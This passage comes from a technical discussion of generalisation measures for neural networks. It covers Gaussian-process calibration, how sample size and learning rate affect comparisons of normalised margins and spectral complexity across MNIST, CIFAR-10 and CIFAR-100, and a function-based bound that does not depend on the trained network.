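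The remaining objection is that the Gaussian process may be a poor guide to modern networks, because it leaves out feature learning and data augmentation. Zhang and Louis say they use it for calibration, not as an authority. They would count it as evidence for a measure computed from trained networks if that measure tracked test error better than the Gaussian process does.

### Comparing tasks under fixed settings

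Sample size probably explains little of the difference between datasets in the 2017 comparisons. MNIST has 10,000 more training images than CIFAR-10. At the rate Nagarajan and Kolter measured, the extra images would shrink MNIST's normalised margins by about 12%, yet those margins were still far larger than CIFAR-10's. CIFAR-100 has as many training images as CIFAR-10, so sample size cannot explain its smaller margins.

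The learning rate is a more serious concern. Bartlett and colleagues used a single step size, and the path norm's reversal shows that an order found at one step size may not hold at another. Repeating the true-label and random-label runs at several learning rates and batch sizes would show whether spectral complexity has the same weakness in a network without normalisation layers.

The function-based bound supports a link between difficulty and simplicity that does not depend on these training choices, but here difficulty is a property of the labels and the architecture together. The bound does not depend on which network training returns, so it has the same value for the good and the poor fits that Liu and colleagues obtained from the same true labels.
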